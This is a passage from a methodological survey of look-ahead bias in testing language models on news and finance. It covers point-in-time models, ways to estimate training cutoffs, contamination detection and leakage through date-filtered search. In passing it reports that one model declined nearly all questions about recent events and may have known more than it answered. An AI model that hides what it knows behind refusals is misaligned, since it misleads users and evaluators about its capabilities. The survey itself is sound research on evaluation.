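Levy (2026), in *Caution Ahead*, found a clearer effect in company accounts. According to Chun He's summary, language models' representations of financial statements predicted changes in earnings mainly when the models had trained on text published after those statements. Levy attributes much of AI models' apparent superiority on accounting and finance tasks to modelling artefacts. The effect is probably clearer than for news headlines because many later documents report the next year's earnings, while nobody writes about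 most one-day share movements. If so, using the Halvick article to predict the company's next annual profit is riskier than using a routine headline to predict the next day's return.

### A trading test on five famous companies

*Look-Ahead-Bench* (Benhenda, 2026) tested point-in-time models in a full trading system, where several AI agents analyse prices, company accounts and market sentiment and then choose a portfolio each month. The agents traded only Apple, Microsoft, Alphabet, Nvidia and Tesla. Benhenda compared April to September 2021 with July to December 2024 because simply holding the five shares earned about 25% in both periods.

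The ordinary models were Meta's Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek 3.2, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. PiT-Inference sells the point-in-time models, called Pitinf, which have a cutoff of January 2020. Each figure is the strategy's return minus the return from holding the shares, in percentage points.

| Strategy | 2021 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | +13.8 | −3.4 | −17.2 |
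| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | +19.3 | +4.0 | −15.3 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | +20.7 | −1.0 | −21.8 |
| Pitinf-Small | −0.3 | +0.1 | +0.3 |
| Pitinf-Medium | +2.4 | +3.3 | +0.9 |
| Pitinf-Large | +6.0 | +7.3 | +1.3 |
| Rule: buy recent winners | +8.0 | +5.8 | −2.2 |
| Rule: buy recent losers | −4.6 | −15.4 | −10.8 |
| Rule: buy when a price trend turns upwards | −27.8 | −17.8 | +9.9 |

All three ordinary models did much worse in 2024, and two of them earned less than holding the shares would have, as one would expect if they had relied on memory in 2021. But the results of the simple trading rules, which have no memory, changed by −10.8 to +9.9 points between the two periods. Each result also rests on only about six monthly decisions over five shares that tended to rise together. The models' falls of 15 to 22 points are larger than those of the simple rules, so memory is a plausible cause,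 but the test cannot show how much of the fall it explains.

Benhenda also argues that memorisation affects larger ordinary models more, but the larger Llama lost less than the smaller one. The Pitinf results are steadier, although the models are proprietary and readers have to trust the developer's cutoff date. The choice of shares also gives memorisation more influence on the results, since models recall the prices of large companies best. Benhenda recommends repeating the test with at least 20 to 30 companies, including small ones, over four or more periods.

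### Updating a model after its cutoff

Researchers can also train an ordinary model further on newer text. Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, did this with six open models from three families, using web pages crawled after each model's cutoff, up to mid-2025. They tested the models on Daily Oracle's daily news questions before and after this training.

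Scores on events after the original cutoff rose for five of the six models, as expected, because the new text could contain the answers. The researchers therefore wrote more questions from pages published after the latest of the new training text, so that no model could have memorised the answers. The scores below are changes in macro-F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to each possible answer, so a model that always says "yes" scores badly.

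| Model | Events after the original cutoff | Events after all training text |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | +0.09 | +0.059 |
| Gemma-3-1B | +0.07 | +0.028 |
| OLMo2-1B | +0.05 | +0.017 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +0.04 | +0.049 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.02 | −0.007 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.01 | +0.023 |
| Average | +0.043 | +0.028 |

The average gain on events that no model could have memorised was about two-thirds of the gain on events that the new text might have covered. Fresher background knowledge therefore seems to help with questions about later events, which supports the recency explanation for falling scores.

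Part of the gain may be unrelated to knowledge. After the update, Gemma's macro-F1 on true-or-false questions about events after its cutoff rose from 0.49 to 0.60, but its accuracy rose only from 56% to 60%, and its macro-F1 on multiple-choice questions rose by 0.01. Gemma may mostly have become less likely to give the same answer every time. Chance variation between training runs is unlikely to explain the average gains, since scores moved by at most 0.015 when the researchers retrained two of the models.

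The update also improved scores on older events for five of the six models. Öncel and colleagues attribute this to the crawls, which repeated much old text because only about 30% to 40% of their web addresses were new. This limits how far Bordt and colleagues' result applies to commercial models. Their small models forgot the planted questions while training on clean new text, but a fresh crawl may train a commercial model on old news again.

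Across all the training settings that Öncel and colleagues tried, models learning new facts lost about 0.6 correct answers for each one they gained. The study covers mainly one round of updating, in English, on models of up to 8 billion parameters.

### The costs of a clean model

Point-in-time models are much weaker than the models that most researchers want to test. In Kelly and colleagues' results, PIT-4B averaged 58% on seven standard tests, compared with 69% for Google's Gemma-3-4B, an ordinary model of the same size. They nevertheless conclude that avoiding look-ahead bias reduces performance very little. BoolQ, in which a model answers yes-or-no questions about a passage, tests the kind of reading that news tests need. PIT-4B scored 63% on it and Gemma-3-4B scored 79%. The fine-tuned version of PIT-4B also followed only about 31% of simple instructions, such as limits on length, so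 researchers may have trouble giving it the prompts they would give a commercial chatbot.

Results from small models may not apply to the largest commercial ones, and a bias that is modest at 4 billion parameters could be much larger in those models. How much they forget is equally uncertain, because developers do not publish the order in which their models process training text or how often each story appears in it.

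A small point-in-time model can still serve as a check on a larger one. Suppose a commercial model's tone scores for profit warnings from 2015 to 2019 predict share prices. If a smaller model with no knowledge of later events produces the same result, the finding does not depend on memory, even if memory exaggerates its size in the commercial model. A failure to reproduce the result is much less informative, because the smaller model may have scored the articles badly.

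## Finding out where a model's training data end

The makers of a point-in-time model know its cutoff because they choose it. Researchers who test a commercial model have only the developer's stated date, the date the model outputs when prompted, and any estimate from their own tests. These dates often disagree, sometimes by more than a year, and an error of a few months is enough to put memorised outcomes into a test set meant to contain only articles published after the cutoff.

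### Measuring surprise month by month

A model usually gives a higher probability to text that it trained on, or to similar text, than to text about people and events it has never met. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, used this to date a model's knowledge without seeing its corpus. They collected 500 New York Times articles for each month from January 2016 to July 2020 and calculated each model's perplexity on the first 256 tokens of every article. They dropped the highest and lowest 2.5% of the results for each month, averaged the rest, and put all the models on one scale:

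relative perplexity = (month's average − lowest month) / (highest month − lowest month)

The curve rose in early 2020 for every model the researchers tested this way. They could check this date because several of the models trained on the Pile, a public corpus whose web pages also end in early 2020.

The test covers only a few months after the rise, because Common Crawl removed the Times's articles over copyright concerns and stopped collecting them. Those months were also the start of the pandemic, when much of the news was about a disease that older text did not mention. In a year without such a large new story, the rise might be more gradual and harder to date. The method also requires the probabilities that a model assigns to a given text, which rules out most commercial models.

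### Different cutoffs for different sources

Cheng and colleagues ran the same test on 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia pages, using monthly versions of each page from April 2016 to April 2023. They define a model's effective cutoff for a source as the month whose version the model matches best, meaning the one with the lowest perplexity.

| Model | Wikipedia copy in the training data | Version that the model matched best |
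|---|---|---|
| Pythia, GPT-Neo and GPT-J | March 2020 | March 2020 |
| RedPajama | March 2023 | Mid-2019 |
| FalconRW | None, as its makers excluded Wikipedia's site | About January 2020 |

RedPajama includes a copy of Wikipedia from 2023, but more than 80% of the Wikipedia text in the corpus came from earlier versions. Much of this older text came from Common Crawl, since a crawl made in 2023 also picks up copies of Wikipedia pages that other sites made years earlier. Deduplication should have removed the extra versions but often failed to. Two copies of the page on the Qing dynasty in FalconRW's corpus differ only in their footnote numbers, and RedPajama's crawl data contain one text about the actor Adam Sandler ten times.

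Pythia provides a check on this explanation. Its training data, the Pile, includes the March 2020 Wikipedia three times by design. A version of Pythia trained without the extra copies matched an older Wikipedia, because stray copies from the web then made up a larger share of the Wikipedia text in its training data.

An effective cutoff of this kind shows when most of the text dates from, but a researcher looking for unseen articles needs the date of the latest text. RedPajama matches the Wikipedia of 2019, but its web pages run to January 2023, so for a model trained on it, an article from 2021 falls within the period covered by its training data. An effective cutoff earlier than the stated one therefore doesn't make news from the months in between safe to use for testing.

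### Questions about dated events

*LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) estimates where a model's training data end by testing it with questions about the news, a method that works on any chatbot. The researchers sampled about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025 and grouped them by story. A language model drafted about 8,400 questions, and the researchers kept 1,713 that nobody could have answered reliably before the news came out, or about seven a week. They kept a question about the date of the actor Adan Canto's death, for example, but rejected questions with predictable answers, such as the date of Cinco de Mayo in 2021.

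A second prompt had a language model score each answer from 0 to 2 for agreement with the correct one. Its scores agreed closely with those of two human raters on 500 questions. The researchers then used an algorithm called PELT to find the dates at which a model's average score changed. In its usual form, PELT chooses the breaks that minimise

total cost = spread of scores around the average of each stretch + penalty × number of breaks

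Adding a break almost anywhere can improve the fit, so the penalty makes the algorithm keep a break only if the averages on either side differ enough to justify it.

The table gives some of the dates from the paper, and newer models from the leaderboard that Pęzik and colleagues keep online.

| Model | Developer's stated cutoff | Model's own answer | Breaks in the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (January 2024 version) | September 2021 | September 2021 | September 2021, April 2022 |
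| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | February 2023, September 2023 |
| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | October 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| GPT-5 | September 2024 | – | June 2024, October 2024 |
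| Claude Opus 4.5 | August 2025 | – | August 2022, January 2025 |

For Grok-4, the last breaks fall close to the stated date. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 up to February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. Pęzik and colleagues call such breaks partial cutoffs and suggest that the developer first trained the model on text up to early 2023, then added a smaller amount of newer text.

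One weakness of that explanation is that twelve of the 35 models in the paper, from nine developers, have their first break in February 2023, and nine companies are unlikely to have ended a training phase in the same month. The questions from March 2023 onwards may concern more obscure events, or news from that spring may be scarcer in the web data that all these companies use. GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, two of the strongest models on the leaderboard, show no drop at that point.

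The monthly scores are more useful than the breaks for choosing test articles. The last break for Claude Opus 4.5 is in January 2025, but the model still scored 0.62 on events from February 2025 and 0.46 on events from April, compared with almost zero from June on. A researcher who treated January as the end of the model's knowledge would have put several months of partly known news into the "unseen" set.

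Some models also know about events after their stated cutoffs. GPT-3.5 averaged 1.40 up to September 2021, its stated cutoff, and scored 1.11 on events of March 2022 but only 0.18 on events of that May. Glasserman and Lin treated headlines from October 2021 onwards as new to GPT-3.5, so this may affect their comparison, although they used an earlier version that may have known less. GPT-5 scored 0.36 and 0.29 on events of October and November 2024, just after its stated cutoff. With about 30 questions a month, that is four or five right answers in each month, compared with about one a month in 2025.

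Scores of zero are harder to interpret, because a developer can train a model to decline questions about recent events. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored zero for almost every month from July 2024, and it declined 99% of the questions after its last break. Google states a cutoff of January 2025, so either the model learned very little from the last six months of its data, or it learned more and declines to answer.

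A few right answers after a cutoff may also come from luck. Some questions have only two possible answers, such as which of two players won a tennis match, and the scoring model sometimes accepted a wrong reply. One model got full marks on 20 of 252 questions about events after its cutoff. The method does not work on very weak models. Qwen2.5-Omni, with 7 billion parameters, averaged 0.04 over the whole period, so there was no drop to detect.

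### Share prices give a different date from news

Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, applied a similar test to 2,226 dated facts about the American economy, including inflation rates, month-end share prices and interest-rate decisions. The questions were multiple choice. The researchers discounted every figure that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's, which left a chance score of about 27%. They placed the end of a model's knowledge at the last quarter in which its accuracy, averaged over two quarters, stayed above

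threshold = (accuracy for 2015–2020 + accuracy by chance) / 2

On economic figures, GPT-5's knowledge ended in the third quarter of 2024, which matches OpenAI's stated date. Llama-3.3-70B's ended in the second quarter of 2021, ten quarters before the date Meta gives. But on LLMLagBench's news questions, Llama scored almost as well for 2022 as for 2021, and the last break in its scores came in September 2023. Its effective cutoff is about two years later for news events than for economic figures. A researcher who used share prices to estimate the model's cutoff and then tested it on news from 2022 would be testing its memory of that news.

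At the threshold, about half of the model's knowledge has already gone. If a model scored 80% for 2015 to 2020, the threshold would be 53.5%, and a calendar quarter on which it scored 50% would count as beyond its knowledge even though that is well above chance. Moving the threshold closer to chance shifted the measured dates for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 by at most one quarter, but even lower thresholds gave unstable dates. Qian and colleagues advise leaving a margin after the measured date and measuring again whenever the developer updates the model.

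Asking the model what it knows is less reliable than either measurement. In another version of the test, each possible answer came with a choice between "I know this value" and "I do not know this value". For facts from before its measured cutoff, GPT-5 chose "I do not know" 46% of the time, yet it had answered 75% of those questions correctly. A researcher who kept only the facts that GPT-5 marked as unknown would have had a badly contaminated set.

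The wording of a question can also hide what a model knows. *ViAdminShift* (2026) covers Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform, which redrew the country's map. Most models that know about the reform still answer with the old map unless the question names the reform. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026), fine-tuned versions of OLMo 2 refused 54% of prompts about recurring events, and gave an answer that was current at the training cutoff in only 25% of cases.

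### What developers mean by a cutoff

Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, point out that developers publish cutoffs to tell users when a model's answers become unreliable, not to separate training data from test data. Some developers, such as Mistral, state no date at all. A stated cutoff may cover only the main body of training text. Developers then tune their models on examples of good answers and on users' preferences. They may collect this data months later, and it can contain newer facts.

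Paleka and colleagues' main example is the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. When asked when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023, it replied that it had no information about such a meeting, consistent with its stated cutoff of October 2023. When the researchers added a system prompt giving its cutoff as November 2023, it answered that they met on 15 November at a summit in San Francisco. Officials did not announce the date until 8 November.

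The researchers acknowledge that this could be a guess, because newspapers had discussed a November visit in October. But the example casts doubt on what looks like the most reassuring row in the table of cutoffs. For this version of GPT-4o, the stated date, the model's own answer and the break in its scores all agree, and it declined 99% of the questions about later events. The three dates could agree only because they all reflect the same training in when to refuse.

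New facts can also reach a model through its system prompt. The prompt for Anthropic's Claude website reportedly included the fact that Donald Trump had taken office on 20 January 2025, although the model's stated cutoff was November 2024. Researchers can avoid this leakage by querying the model directly instead of through the website and writing their own system prompt.

### Testing a single article

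If dates are uncertain, a researcher might try to check each article separately. Membership inference does this with statistics such as perplexity. In its simplest form, a test declares that a text x was in the training corpus if

P(x) ≥ ξ

where P(x) is the probability that the model assigns to the text and ξ is a threshold chosen by the tester. Other versions compare P(x) with the probability of a slightly altered copy, or with the probability that a second model gives to the same text.

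Fu, Uzuner and colleagues (2025), in *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?*, reviewed 50 papers on methods for detecting data contamination and tested three of the assumptions behind them. For each kind of text, they used up to 1,000 items that a model had trained on and up to 1,000 from the same collection that it had not. They measured success by AUC, on which guessing scores 50%.

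On text from the main stage of training, the tests' average AUC ranged from 49% to 53% across the highlighted kinds of text. Pythia's perplexity on scientific papers averaged 7.9 for those it had seen and 8.0 for those it had not, with a standard deviation between papers of about 3.7. The tests worked much better on some of the small fine-tuning sets, with an AUC as high as 99% on one medical collection, but not on others.

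Averaging explains how Cheng and colleagues could date a whole month of news. If news articles vary as much as those papers, the average over 500 articles has a standard error of about 0.17, so a rise of one point between months would be obvious, though it would be undetectable in a single article.

A more serious problem arises when the seen and unseen texts are of different kinds. When Fu and colleagues paired seen texts from one domain with unseen texts from another, the AUC became very high or very low depending on which domain was easier to predict, because the test was detecting the domain. They also cite earlier work suggesting that some apparent successes on Wikipedia articles reflected new events in the unseen articles.

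News from after a model's cutoff always differs from older news, because it mentions ministers, companies and wars that were not in the training data. Suppose this gives a model an average perplexity of 12 on articles from before its cutoff and 16 on later ones. A threshold of 14 would classify most older articles as seen and most newer ones as unseen, so the test would look accurate. But it would also flag a 2019 report on Halvick Pumps from a local paper that was never crawled, because the training data covered that period. It would miss an article that entered the training data in the last weeks before the cutoff, if the names in it were still rare. Ravichander and colleagues' test of surprising words is open to the same objection, since its unseen articles were all newer than the Times articles.

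A fair evaluation needs articles the model was trained on and articles it was not, all from the same months and, ideally, the same newspapers. Outside researchers can build such an evaluation only for models whose training data are public. Fu and colleagues checked the ten leading models on one leaderboard in October 2024 and found that none had disclosed its full training data.

### Using the release date

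The safest public boundary is the model's release date. Paleka and colleagues note that nearly all developers leave the parameters of a numbered version unchanged after release, so those parameters cannot contain anything published later. With an open model, a researcher can download the parameters and be certain they have not changed. Later information can still reach a model through changes to its system prompt or through web searches during the test.

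The date must belong to the exact version of the model. Pęzik and colleagues list a release date of January 2025 for DeepSeek-R1-0528, but the original R1 came out that month. The "0528" stands for 28 May, so a researcher relying on the earlier date could have treated four months of possible training data as new. A general name such as "GPT-4o" can also refer to different versions over time, and Qian and colleagues left one model out of their study because they could not verify which version they were accessing.

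Paleka and colleagues suggest an easier alternative, which is to add a few months to the stated cutoff. That might have been enough for GPT-5, whose scores fell to almost nothing within three months of that date. It would have failed for GPT-3.5, which still showed considerable knowledge of events seven months after its stated cutoff.

Using the release date discards articles published between a model's stated cutoff and its release. GPT-5's stated cutoff is 30 September 2024 and OpenAI released it on 7 August 2025, so the rule discards about ten months of articles, most of which the model had probably never seen. It discards about a year of articles for Llama-3.3-70B and about three months for Claude Opus 4.5.

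A researcher who tests a model soon after its release may have only a few weeks of usable news. That can still provide thousands of headlines for a task such as predicting the next day's share price, though many will concern the same few events. It provides very little for questions that take months to settle, such as whether Halvick's profits recover. Paleka and colleagues warn that success on short forecasts may not carry over to long ones, and that the period available for testing is shrinking as cutoffs move closer to release dates and new models arrive faster. If developers began to update their models continuously, there might be no such period.

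## Test sets drawn from periods the model has not seen

Once researchers have chosen a boundary date, they can test the model on articles published after it. Studies did this before ChatGPT existed, and the early ones already had to decide how new the articles should be and how closely they should resemble older news.

### Early choices of date

*Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?* (Dou, Forbes and colleagues, 2021) describes Scarecrow, a method for finding errors in machine-written news. The researchers gave several models the first sentence of a real article, had each write the next 80 to 145 tokens, and paid people to mark the mistakes. GPT-3 had trained on Common Crawl pages from 2016 to 2019. Given an article from those years, it might have copied the real continuation, in which case the annotators would have been marking a journalist's writing instead of the model's.

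The researchers also avoided articles from February 2020 onwards, because coverage of COVID-19 had begun to change news writing on almost every subject. They used only articles from January 2020, which were new to GPT-3 but still resembled the news it had trained on. This narrow sample could not show how the models would handle a major new event.

Muñoz-Ortiz, Gómez-Rodríguez and Vilares (2024), in *Contrasting Linguistic Patterns in Human and LLM-Generated News Text*, relied on the models' release dates instead. They tested four sizes of Meta's LLaMA, Falcon 7B and Mistral 7B on 13,371 New York Times articles published from 1 October 2023 to 24 January 2024, after all six models had been released. This method worked even for Mistral, whose developer does not disclose its training data. Each model received an article's headline and first three words and wrote an opening paragraph, which the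 researchers compared with the newspaper's own. About 26% of the articles were reviews, editorials, obituaries and similar pieces. This did not harm the study, but a comparison with an older set of plain news reports would have confused a difference in genre with a difference in memorisation.

Two studies from 2023 used newer articles from the same outlets as the original tests. *Summarization is (Almost) Dead* rebuilt summarisation tests with articles from after September 2021, when the training data of OpenAI's models ended. *Estimating Contamination via Perplexity* checked whether models had been trained on XSum, which consists of BBC articles, by comparing it with BBC articles from June 2023 of the same average length. LLaMA-30B predicted XSum better than even the older BBC articles that served as the baseline for memorised text. The rebuilt summarisation tests had only 50 items each,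 far too few to detect a moderate gap between old and new articles.

Current studies still collect fresh articles by hand or through a news service. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) used 200 science articles that The Guardian published between 6 July and 29 October 2025. For *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (2026), researchers wrote 200 questions about specific facts in news articles from 17 and 18 November 2025, and 200 general questions on the same themes. They warn that earlier reports may have foreshadowed some of the events. A new article does not always contain new information. For example, a profit warning in November can confirm what analysts had been predicting since June.

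### How LiveNewsBench makes its questions

Some projects have automated this work so they can repeat it. *LiveNewsBench* (Zhang, McKeown and Muresan, 2026) tests how well models find answers on the web, using events from November and December 2025.

The software starts with Wikipedia's archive of current events. GPT-4.1 turns each event into a search query, and the software looks for articles from about 100 approved outlets, dated from three days before the event to eleven days after it. It downloads archived copies, because live pages can change, and ends up with about five articles per event. GPT-5.1 then writes a question that requires information from several of the articles and has a short, factual answer. GPT-5.1 answers the question again from the articles, and the software drops the question if the two answers differ.

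One of the researchers reviewed the remaining questions, rejected about 15%, and stopped after accepting 200. An outside researcher checked 100 of these decisions and agreed with 92%. The whole release, which also includes questions about earlier events for training search systems, cost about $700.

The researchers then ran the models with no access to the web, where any correct answer must come from the model itself.

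| Model | Without web access | With up to five searches |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 21.5% | 74.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 20.5% | 60.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.0% | 72.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.0% | 82.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking | 10.0% | 84.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 10.0% | 27.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.5% | 49.5% |

The scores in the middle column are lower than those on older tests. On FreshQA, which keeps a fixed list of questions and updates the answers, seven of the models scored 55% to 74% without web access.

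### What the remaining correct answers mean

Leakage probably accounts for less than half of a 21.5% score on events after the cutoff. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-8B all came out before November 2025, so their parameters cannot contain reports of what happened that November and December, yet they answered 3.5% to 14% of the questions correctly.

Zhang and colleagues found that the models had sometimes reached correct answers by reasoning. One question asked which American agency had attacked a Venezuelan dock that smugglers were said to use. Several models answered the CIA, which has a long history of covert operations abroad. Models can also reason from earlier reporting on the build-up to an event, and a lenient grader can increase the number of answers marked correct.

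GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro came out during the test period, so their release dates do not rule out that they memorised some outcomes. But stronger models also guess better, and newer ones have more recent background knowledge. GPT-5.2 leads GPT-4.1 by 7.5 points, only about two standard errors with 200 questions.

The score without the web is therefore best treated as a floor, the score a model can reach with no access to the answer. Subtracting it changes how the models compare. GPT-5.2 beat GPT-4.1 by 1.5 points when both could search, but searching raised GPT-4.1's score by 58.5 points and GPT-5.2's by 52.5.

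Clues in the questions can greatly raise the score a model gets by guessing. Paleka and colleagues found that even weak classifiers could exploit shortcuts to answer more than 80% of Daily Oracle's yes-or-no questions correctly. News articles mostly describe things that happened, so a question written from one can be specific enough to hint that the answer is yes. One asked whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand.

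### Questions that nobody can answer yet

ForecastBench avoids memorised answers by asking about events that have not happened. Its creator, the Forecasting Research Institute, takes some questions from prediction markets, where people bet on future events, and generates others from databases of armed conflicts, economic statistics and share prices. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the system collects new questions and outcomes every night. Models estimate the probability of each event, and the system scores these estimates once the outcome is known.

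Writing questions before their outcomes are known also removes a logical clue that affects tests built afterwards. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. If a test built in 2025 includes only questions with known answers, the answer must be no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. They found that the answers to at least 3.8% of the questions in one forecasting test set and at least 10% in another could be deduced this way.

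The disadvantage is having to wait for events to settle the questions. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* notes that only a fraction of the questions have been settled, mostly those with short time horizons. Constantly renewing the questions also makes scores from different years hard to compare. On an early set of 200 questions in 2024, a group of superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of prediction) had an average squared error of 0.096, against 0.122 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.133 for GPT-4o, as Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) report in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the gap was closing. Good Judgment objected in *Not So Fast* that the human scores still came from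 that one exercise in 2024, so the institute had to rely on statistical methods to compare them with later model scores. Good Judgment's business is superforecasting, so it has a stake in the answer, but its objection is correct, though limited.

The approach also works only for questions about future events. No later event will show whether an article was negative in tone, so the closest equivalent for a test of tone or summarisation is to run the model on articles published that morning.

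### Search results from after the date

A held-out period protects a test only if the model cannot look up the answers. Researchers who want a model to forecast from past news often let it search the web with the engine's date filter set to the day of the question. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested such filters on 393 settled questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. For each question, they collected about 100 pages from Google and slightly fewer from DuckDuckGo, with the date limit set to the day the question opened. A language model then graded each page for information from after that day.

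| Finding | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Pages with information from after the limit | 33.2% | 34.5% |
| Questions with at least one page that gave a strong clue or the answer | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| Questions with at least one page that gave the answer | 41.0% | 54.8% |

The model gave the same grade as people on only 76% of 134 pages, but most of the differences were of a single grade.

Many of the leaks came from pages that their owners had edited after publication. For a 2021 question about North Korean missile tests, Google returned a tracking page first published in 2017 that listed launches up to 2023. It also returned a 2016 article whose text contained no later information, but whose sidebar carried a headline about a launch in December 2023. Other pages had false dates. One was marked as last updated in 2020 but mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023. A page can also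 leak by omission, as when a timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran runs to 2025 and lists no war.

Later information appeared more often in results for older questions, because the pages had had more time to change. About 46% of Google's results for questions from 2021 contained it, compared with 27% for questions from 2025.

To measure the effect on forecasts, the researchers gave gpt-oss-120b the pages for 93 questions from 2025, after its training cutoff. Its average squared error was 0.244 with no pages and 0.242 with clean pages, hardly better than the 0.25 it would get by always answering 50%. With pages that gave strong clues or the answer, the error fell to 0.108. All 93 questions had at least one page that gave the answer, so a typical set of questions would show a smaller drop.

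Removing the leaky pages does not fully solve the problem, because today's search engine also ranks the old pages. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a date limit of December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became world-famous only during the pandemic. Filtering can also distort the evidence. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) describes a system for searching the live web as of a past date. Its filter has access to the answer to each question, and it once withheld a legitimate forecast of an award nomination, published two days before the announcement, because the forecast had turned out to be right.

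### Dating articles by when a crawler copied them

A stored copy of a page cannot change, so several recent projects search an archive instead of the live web. For their forecasting study *The Corroboration Illusion*, Lu and Zhang (September 2026) collected 17.4 million English articles from Common Crawl's news archive for June 2024 to September 2025. The articles' stated dates ranged from 1995 to 2029, so the researchers used the time at which the crawler had copied each page instead. For each question, the forecasting system could retrieve only articles copied in the 60 days before the question's date. A check of 10,000 retrieved articles found none from outside this period.

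That check confirms only that the software applied the rule. As with point-in-time models, the protection comes from the fact that a copy cannot contain information about anything that happened after the crawler made it.

A late crawl date does not show that an article is new, because the article may have been published long before it was copied. If a newspaper moved its archive to a new address in 2026, the crawler would have copied the 2019 Halvick story that year, and a researcher who selected test articles by crawl date would have wrongly counted it as unseen. Evidence given to a model needs an early crawl date, but test articles need a publication date after the boundary. It is worth searching the archive for earlier copies of the same text to check that date.

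*FutureSim* (2026) also chose an offline archive, of 7.36 million articles, after finding faults in the date filters of commercial search services. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, combined the two approaches in a test called FABench. A model can search 20.1 million archived news pages and the live web, but a second model first reads each web page and withholds it if it contains anything from after the date of the question, or if the timing is unclear. The second model does not see the question. It withheld 16% of about 300,000 pages. When the researchers had it review 3,087 pages again with more careful reasoning, only 14 that it had passed turned out to contain later information.

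For most tone and summary tests, the simplest protection is to turn off web access, since the article contains everything the model needs.

### A worked design for a tone test

Suppose that in December 2026 a researcher wants to know how well GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 judge whether company news is positive, neutral or negative. It helps that neither is the newest model. The later of the two came out in November 2025, so neither can have been trained on the full year of news since then.

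The researcher records the exact version of each model and queries it directly instead of through a chatbot website, with web search off. The newer period runs from 1 December 2025 to 30 November 2026. The older one covers the same months three years earlier, so both sets include seasonal news such as annual results. It ends ten months before GPT-5's stated cutoff, so later coverage of the stories had time to enter the model's training data. The researcher discards articles from the two years in between as a safety margin, because nobody knows which of them the models have seen.

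The researcher draws 400 newer articles at random from the business pages of several outlets, with no more than one article per event. The earlier calculation required only about 310 for a gap of eight points. Random selection stops the researcher from choosing memorable stories.

Each newer article in the test set is matched with an older one from the same outlet, of similar length, and about the same kind of event at a company of similar size. A profit warning from a small manufacturer in 2026 might be paired with one from 2023. *Knowledge Synthesis Review Framework* (2026) did not match articles this way. It tested how accurately models extracted details from 60 news documents, 27 of them published after the training cutoffs, and found no loss of accuracy on the newer ones. But the newer documents were mostly uniform articles from major outlets, which are easier to extract details from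 than the mixed older material, so the result is weak evidence about memorisation.

**Control without the article.** The researcher first asks each model to guess the tone from the outlet, the date and the company's name alone, then gives it the article and asks again. People rate the same articles to provide the right answers. Here is an invented result for one model, in a sample where always answering "neutral" would be right 40% of the time:

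| | Older articles | Newer articles |
|---|---|---|
| Without the article | 56% | 41% |
| With the article | 84% | 79% |

Without the article text, the model does no better on the newer articles than it would by always answering "neutral". It does 15 points better on the older articles than on the newer ones, with a 95% interval of about 8 to 22 points for 400 articles in each set. The model has evidently retained some information about how the older stories turned out. With the text, the gap is only 5 points, and the interval runs from just below zero to about 10. A researcher who tested the model only with the text might have reported no significant evidence of memory.

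Subtracting one gap from the other would be a mistake, because a model relies less on memory when it can read the article. Part of the 15 points may also come from general knowledge of 2023, which a matched clean control model would help to separate.

The main result is the 79% for the newer articles, with the 84% for the older ones reported beside it. Pooling all 800 articles would give 81.5%, which is not the result for either period. The human raters also had some hindsight, but at most a year of it for the newer articles.

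Researchers can test summaries in the same way. For the control, the researcher gives the model only the headline and asks for a summary. If the headline about Halvick's forecast cut omits the £31 million figure but the summary includes it, the model has recalled the figure. For each period, the researcher can count how many facts from a reference summary the model supplies this way, then score the summaries it writes with the full article.

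### When a test set expires

The 400 newer articles are unseen only for models whose training ended before December 2025. The Guardian's science articles from 2025 were a sensible choice for the models in that study, but they all fall within the training period of GPT-5.5, whose data run to December 2025. Wang and colleagues write that a test set "expires" once models are trained past its date. The articles remain a valid test of the older models.

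Several projects plan for this:

- Zhang and colleagues promise a new LiveNewsBench every quarter, and to keep checking a part of it by hand for at least two years if enough people use it. Questions that are too old for testing become training material.
- FABench takes a date as its input and writes questions about events that were still open on that date, so its makers can run it again for a later one. The current set has 287 questions dated 1 July 2026, and an earlier run for 1 March produced 532. Unlike ForecastBench, it does not have to wait, because the events have already been settled.
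- ForecastBench adds questions continuously.

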